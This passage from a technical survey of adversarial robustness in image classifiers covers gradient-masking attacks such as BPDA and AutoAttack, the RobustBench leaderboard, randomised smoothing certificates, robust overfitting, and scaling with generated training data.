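Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. If the defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, both 0.62 and 0.63 become 0.6, and the slope is zero. But rounding barely changes the image, so an attacker can compute the network's answer with the rounding and then compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Athalye's team call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. More generally, BPDA replaces the step with any similar smooth function, but only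 when computing the gradient.

Stochastic gradients occur when the defence changes the image or the network at random, so each gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network in a loop, using each output as the next input. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to less than $10^{-30}$, which is too small to guide an attack. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

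Masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. Athalye and his co-authors list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does more harm than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does more harm than a white-box one.
- An attack without any limit on the size of the alteration still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not make the attack more successful.

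Developers can misread the signs of gradient masking. Tramèr's group examined an ensemble that gives each class a binary code and trains each network to predict one digit of it. The ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. Accuracy should have fallen to chance level or below, but the developers took the falling curve as evidence against masking. The attacks had fallen short because of a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code. Tramèr's group removed it, used a better loss and attacked each image repeatedly. At a limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 5%.

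### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye's team examined nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to see how common obfuscated gradients were. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
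|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
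| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one that a GAN can generate | MNIST | 55% |

The developers of random resizing had considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye's team reduced this to zero by averaging gradients over the random choices, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

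Defense-GAN resisted many attacks partly because its search for the nearest image that its GAN could generate was inexact. The team found adversarial examples among the images the GAN could generate. An exact search would have left these unchanged, but the actual search altered many of them, so only 45% of attacks succeeded.

The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its published claims. PGD training adds no component that blocks gradients, and its training attack follows the same gradients that a white-box attacker would use. A network could still learn to mask its gradients, but the masking would have to defeat a multi-step search that starts from a new random point each time. Mądry's group had also checked for all the warning signs. Two years later, a stronger test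 by Croce and Hein lowered the released network's accuracy only from the published 47.04% to 44.04%.

Adversarial training makes a model resistant only to perturbations within the set used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks bounded by other norms.

### Thirteen later defences

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by its developers. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and showed that all of them were substantially less robust than claimed. They chose papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes, and they reported every case.

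Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack from earlier work without adapting it to the new defence. One defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with several others and averages the resulting scores. Its developers reported that it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under attack from 42.5% to about 57%. Their adaptive attack averaged the alterations from several PGD runs, each of which had been ineffective. Tramèr's group instead ran PGD through the blending step, so that every gradient accounted for the blending. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as without the defence.

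Another defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the scores change. It catches examples from PGD, which the network tends to classify with unusually high confidence, and examples from attacks that look for the smallest alteration, which lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the answer. Tramèr's team instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise during the search. The detector's developers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate at 8/255, but it caught none of the new attack's examples, all of which fooled the classifier.

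These attacks used only known techniques. The hard part was working out which component of a defence mattered and which loss would defeat it. No single method would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### Training on a weak attack

Researchers also combined several of these defences with adversarial training, and some combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding is one example. With ten levels, it turns a colour value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Ordinary PGD can't make small steps on such a code, so the developers designed a special attack and trained the network on seven steps of it. The network then kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack, far above Mądry's result.

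A black-box attack was already more effective than the white-box one, which is one of the warning signs. It used adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and reduced the accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The training attack could no longer find the network's errors, so training could not correct them.

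The other surviving defence from ICLR 2018, cascade adversarial training, relies partly on a fixed set of examples. Its developers attack one network with a multi-step method, store the resulting examples, and train a second network on them together with fresh one-step examples. Athalye's team could not disprove the defence's claims, but these were modest: about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry's PGD training. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the method of attack may not explain the whole difference. However, one would expect such a difference if the stored examples no longer contained the second network's worst errors.

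An attack on the current weights is not enough if it is too weak against the complete defence, including any image preprocessing.

### AutoAttack

Few developers have the time or the incentive to design a good attack on their own defence. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that needs no tuning. They saw a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons why PGD overestimates robustness.

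Cross-entropy depends on the scale of a network's scores. Suppose the scores for three labels are 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. Multiplying them all by 100 does not change the answer, but it brings the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

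Here $c$ is the score for the correct label, $w$ is the highest score for any wrong label, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example the ratio is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The ratio is positive only if the network is wrong.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point found so far.
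2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR makes a separate search for each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
4. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Each image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein applied the suite to 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%, which moved it from about 20 points above Mądry's network to 17 points below it.

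On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack was often the most effective of the four. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either version of APGD. This is a mild form of the second warning sign. It probably occurred because the network had learned brightness thresholds, and a pixel below the threshold has no gradient.

### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

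According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the RobustBench leaderboard is the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, although it lists no undefended networks for comparison. Its organisers run the tests themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop for each input. These correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The organisers accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer this to admitting defences that AutoAttack can't measure reliably. An excluded defence might still work, but testing it would require an attack designed for it.

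AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that meets the rules. The developers of one network with k-Winners-Take-All reported 52.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%. After this case, the organisers added a warning for whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

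Another problem with a fixed public test is that developers can fit their defences to it. Suppose two networks each have a true robust accuracy of 50%, but AutoAttack misses errors on 1% of images for the first and 4% for the second. The first then scores 51% and the second 54%. A developer who tries many variants and publishes the highest-scoring one will tend to pick a network on which AutoAttack's four attacks do badly, even without intending to cheat. This is partly why the organisers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

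It is hard to tell how much this has distorted the rankings. In 2021 the three leading CIFAR-10 networks lost at most 0.06 points when their developers added another gradient-based attack. Robey's BETA attack also agreed closely with AutoAttack on nine leading networks. But these attacks all use gradients and could miss the same errors. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes software that selects a combination of attacks automatically, but it draws them from AutoAttack's components, so it may miss those errors too.

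Attacks can also overfit to the networks they are tested on. Researchers often test new attacks on the same two well-known networks, and on one of them, Mądry's, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. Croce, Andriushchenko and their co-authors therefore published a collection of more than 80 robust networks for testing attacks.

### Proof by interval bounds

Another way to deal with unknown attacks is to prove that none can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides the methods for proving this into exact and conservative ones. An exact method decides whether the perturbation set contains an input that changes the network's answer. This takes so much computation that, by 2019, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. A conservative method either proves that no such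 input exists or reaches no conclusion, so it may fail to certify a robust network.

Interval bounds are a simple, conservative method. They replace each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculate a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no allowed attack can change the answer.

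The ranges computed by interval arithmetic tend to become too wide. Suppose the attacker can set $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes $a = x_1 - x_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and another computes $b = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the next layer computes $b - a$, interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 0.8, because it treats $a$ and $b$ as if the attacker could choose them separately. But $b - a$ equals $2x_2$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A network that answers correctly whenever this result is above 0.1 is therefore robust here, but interval bounds can't prove it. In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

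Certified training deals with this by minimising a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss, rather than the loss on the worst input a search has found. But the network has to be simple enough for the bound to stay tight. Cohen and his co-authors note that one leading method drove many weights and filters to zero, and that no method based on bounds had scaled to ImageNet.

### Randomised smoothing

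Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It starts with any base classifier $f$ and builds a new classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to many copies, asks $f$ to label each one, and chooses the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value receives an independent random change with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every alteration with an L2 norm below

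$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above the mean. The runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p_A$, and using that value simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28$, or about 0.64. Other probabilities give these radii at the same noise level:

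| Share of noisy copies with the top label | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The proof considers the worst case for an $f$ that labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does the most harm if a flat boundary at right angles to it separates the right label from a wrong one. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5 towards the boundary, 61% of the cloud still lies on the correct side. At 0.64 the share falls to half, and beyond that the answer can change. Any other base classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly does at least as well.

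Cohen's team also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary could always have produced them. The guarantee does not depend on the structure of $f$, so it holds for networks of any size.

In practice, $f$ has to learn from noisy images because they look quite different from clean ones. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers also obtained larger certified radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training. The attack used in training can therefore help produce a classifier whose robustness doesn't depend on that attack being strong.

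### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying an image on one graphics processor took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Sampling also limits the radius the method can certify to about $3.8\sigma$, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

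Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image, even within the certified radius, to bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier keeps declining.

More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it can certify the stated radius. Cohen's ImageNet results show the trade-off:

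| L2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, an adversarially trained ImageNet network had 55.3% accuracy on clean images and 28.3% under AutoAttack at the largest of these radii. The certified accuracy is less than half the AutoAttack figure. The two results come from different networks, so the gap combines a real difference in robustness with attacks that AutoAttack missed and robustness that the smoothing proof could not establish.

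Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network from a certified-training method, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Its developers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32% under any such perturbation, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. A better attack could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. The network was also the most robust of the nine MNIST networks they tested. However, they judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations.

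A certificate covers only the set of perturbations considered in its proof. Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an L2 distance, which gives only a weak guarantee under the L-infinity limits that most of the literature uses. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by just under 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the same radius covers a change to every value of less than half the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct, so a smoothed classifier can receive a large certificate for an image that it labels wrongly.

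## From robustness on training data to robustness on new data

PGD training can make a network robust on almost every image it trains on. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it had learned to recognise the objects. The fifth condition for robustness, that the training sample represents the distribution, did not hold. On MNIST, the same method left only a small gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

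### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on test images when training continues for longer, whereas ordinary image networks rarely get worse on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

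They called this robust overfitting. It is a gradual decline, unlike the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried. (SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
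| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best during training. Much of the apparent progress over PGD training since 2017 had come from the choice of when to stop. TRADES, a 2019 method whose loss weighs accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which researchers regarded as a large advance. That figure came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

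Choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy can inflate the reported result, because the test data should play no part in the choice. One experiment measured this bias by using 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint of a smaller network. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set, so the bias was only 0.2 percentage points.

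None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better than early stopping. With that network trained to the end, the best penalty on large weights gave 47.0%, cutout (which blanks out part of each training image) gave 51.2%, and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) gave 50.9%. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly only made the decline smoother and reduced the peak. Wider networks also overfitted, but their best and final results both improved with size, so excess capacity alone does not explain the decline.

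### Why robustness declines

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. A network that detects only wheels can reduce its cross-entropy from 2.30, for ten equally probable labels, to 0.69, for two. Reducing it further requires features that separate cars from trucks, and at that stage the wheels are unhelpful because they raise the score for the wrong vehicle. Continued training therefore shifts weight to features that only one class has. On a new image under attack, the wheels would still have helped to rule out the other eight classes.

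To measure this, they multiply each feature of an attacked test image by its weight for the correct class, average the results within each class, and compare the averages between classes. If two classes rely on the same features, their averages point in similar directions. On CIFAR-10 this similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked, and had fallen considerably by epoch 200. They found the same drop from the best checkpoint to the final one with other datasets, norms and architectures. Both robust overfitting and the loss of shared features were milder at a perturbation limit of 2/255 than at 8/255.

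Their account also explains why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies labels such as "80% car, 15% truck", so training penalizes the first network less for using wheels, a feature that cars and trucks share. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%, and in their own distillation experiment the use of shared features hardly changed between the best and the final checkpoint.

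The two declines happen together, but this evidence doesn't establish that one causes the other. Wei and colleagues believe that the network also memorises its training images together with their alterations, and memorisation could reduce both robustness and the use of shared features. Other researchers have blamed label noise, or studied how the loss differs between training examples. Softer labels should also help if altered images no longer quite fit their labels, so the distillation result doesn't favour either explanation.

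### How much data robustness needs

Early stopping recovers about eight points on CIFAR-10 but leaves most of the gap between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues argue that part of it is unavoidable with so few images, because robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. They prove this for an artificial problem with two classes. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ input values drawn from

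$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes are round clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1, and every input value receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Even when $\sigma$ is as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean inputs.

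Under an L-infinity limit $\epsilon$, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness lies between two bounds:

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and the upper bound applies to limits between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For a fixed limit, robust learning therefore needs roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data as ordinary learning.

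A numerical case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, every entry of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 5. The learner multiplies its one training example by that example's label and uses the result as the weights. On a new example, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. But most of each weight is noise, and the weights' absolute values average about 4.1. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.25 can lower the margin by 0.25 times the sum of these absolute values, or about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

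Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the classifier is nearly always right. With a million input values and no attacker, one example is still enough when $\sigma$ is as large as 15.8, but reducing the noise in the weights to the same level as before takes 40 examples. The noise averages out in ordinary classification because it is as likely to help as to hurt, but the attacker can exploit it in every weight at once.

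The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. A few examples give only a rough estimate of $\mu$. If the best estimate has no entry larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract that estimate from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. A learner with only the training data then can't tell the two classes apart.

The proof assumes that $\mu$ is drawn at random, so the learner has no prior knowledge of it, and that the noise is close to the highest level at which one example suffices. Photographs are not distributed in round clouds with independent noise in every pixel, and image networks have useful built-in assumptions, such as that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. The theorem therefore shows that a large gap can exist, but it does not predict how large the gap is for CIFAR-10.

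A second model from Schmidt and colleagues shows that the number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. Every input value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value back to $+1$ or $-1$ removes any alteration smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST resembles this model because its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, while on CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough for both clean and robust accuracy to level off, and clean accuracy did so with far fewer images.

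### Unlabelled images

If too little data is what limits robustness on new examples, the additional data may not need labels, because checking whether a network's answer changes within the perturbation set doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that, for a problem with Gaussian classes, unlabelled examples can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning.

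An ordinary classifier first labels the extra images, and these labels are then used in adversarial training as if they were correct. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Yair Carmon and colleagues, is the best-known work on this approach. Rice and colleagues tested it with Carmon's set of 500,000 images, drawn from a large collection of tiny web pictures. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.3% without the extra images. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. But results varied so much from epoch to epoch that the average at the end of training was only 52.9%.

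*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also reports substantial gains on CIFAR-10 from easily collected unlabelled images outside the original distribution, and describes settings in which these help more than images from within it.

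*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra data can sometimes widen the performance gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

### Generated images

In 2021 Gowal and colleagues replaced collected images with ones from generative models. Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues used better diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, and reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

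Wu, Song and colleagues measured the gain most clearly in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. They trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones, and tested it with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 66.73% |
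| 50% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 73.56% |

The total gain is almost 17 points, but some of it comes from avoiding robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues always tested the final checkpoint, and the network in the first row was trained on the same 50,000 images a thousand times. Early stopping would probably have raised that network's score.

The success of generated images also qualifies the argument from sample complexity. The usual CIFAR-10 generators are trained on the same 50,000 training images, so their output adds no information about the distribution. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. Much of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 must therefore have come from how networks used the training images, rather than from too little information in them.

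### A scaling law

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far robustness could rise with more generated images and larger networks. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using nearly every image only once per network. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be 0 for a perfect generator. The scores ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best.

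They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Only better images can lower the third, which remains at 0.48 even with perfect images. The linear function $1.2575 - 0.7496L$ converts the loss $L$ into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

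Within its range, the formula accurately predicted the loss for two image sets not used to fit it. It also implied that the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training budget and had been trained on too few images. With the same budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images, and it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack. Their best network, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, reached 73.71%.

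Training the best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. With the published constants, which are rounded, the formula gives these predictions for larger budgets:

| Setting | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network so far, FID about 1.75 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.564 | 73.5% |
| No limit on size or data, FID 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 | 83.4% |
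| $10^{25}$ operations, perfect images | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.480 | 85.7% |
| $10^{30}$ operations, perfect images | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.480 | 88.7% |
| No limit, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The last row shows the plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90% on these attacked images, and that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ operations to match them. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors used to train large AI models.

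The runs behind the formula used at most about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion, and to a quality of generated image that no generator has achieved. Near the plateau, small errors in the fit have huge effects on the required computation, because going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{30}$ operations raises the predicted accuracy by only three points. The team fitted a second formula that could also account for the poorest images, and its floor was 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, that puts the plateau at 86.8%, so no amount of computation would reach the human score.

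The constants also describe one family of networks trained in one way. A different architecture or training method could have a lower floor or a steeper curve. The evidence still suggests that, for these networks and datasets, gaining more than a few points through scale alone would take very large increases in size. Both formulas support this, regardless of exactly where the plateau lies.

### What people see in the attacked images

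A floor in a fitted curve could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause in the images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The claim that people fail on about a tenth of attacked images comes from this estimate.

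The team judged fewer images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like a dog. The others no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%.

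Three labellers from the research team are a small and unusual sample. They scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of those too. Some of the human error therefore comes from pictures that were hard even when clean. The assumption that people would get all the other images right pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Given these uncertainties, the close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck.

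The invalid images are stronger evidence than the match. In each one, an alteration within the allowed limit of 8/255 changed what people saw. A classifier that agreed with human judgement on all of them would score at most 92.7% on the benchmark. The true ceiling may be lower, because the attack was designed to fool one network, not people. A network could still score higher by predicting the original labels, but it would then have to label an image that looks like a dog as a horse, for example.

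### Current records

Several groups have since passed 73.71% on CIFAR-10. All the figures below use the L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet with MeanSparse | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet with a distance-based classifier | 76.4% | Its developer's own attacks |

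Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate. They had done poorly on small datasets because they overfit easily, but generated images removed much of that problem. Wu and colleagues raised their result from 72.17% to 74.97% by training the larger of their two networks for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. That network reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100.

MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, has the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, according to a July 2026 count by *VanillaBench* that lists no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024. It modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features around their average. This can also flatten gradients, so testing with attacks designed for MeanSparse would be more convincing than testing with AutoAttack alone.

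The highest claimed robustness needs more caution. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, took the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues and replaced its final layer with one that picks the class whose typical features are closest to the image's. Those typical features depend partly on the other images in the batch and on the original classifier's predictions for them. A tiny alteration to an image can flip one of these predictions and abruptly shift the typical features.

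Wang acknowledges that this design obscures gradients, and therefore tested it by attacking smoother stand-ins for the network and by adding the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy under these attacks was 74.1% with the original final layer and 76.4% with the new one. Earlier defences that obscured gradients often failed against attacks designed specifically for them, which is a good reason to wait for an independent adaptive attack before treating 76.4% as a record.

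On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Rice and colleagues tested a released network in 2020 and found 37.3% robust accuracy under PGD. Wu and colleagues reported that transformers led the ImageNet rankings by 2025. On a sample of 5,000 images, Wang measured robust accuracy of 58.3% and 58.5% for two leading networks, and 60.6% and 60.5% with the new final layer. These gains depend on the same untested defence as the CIFAR-10 claim.

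## The cost in ordinary accuracy

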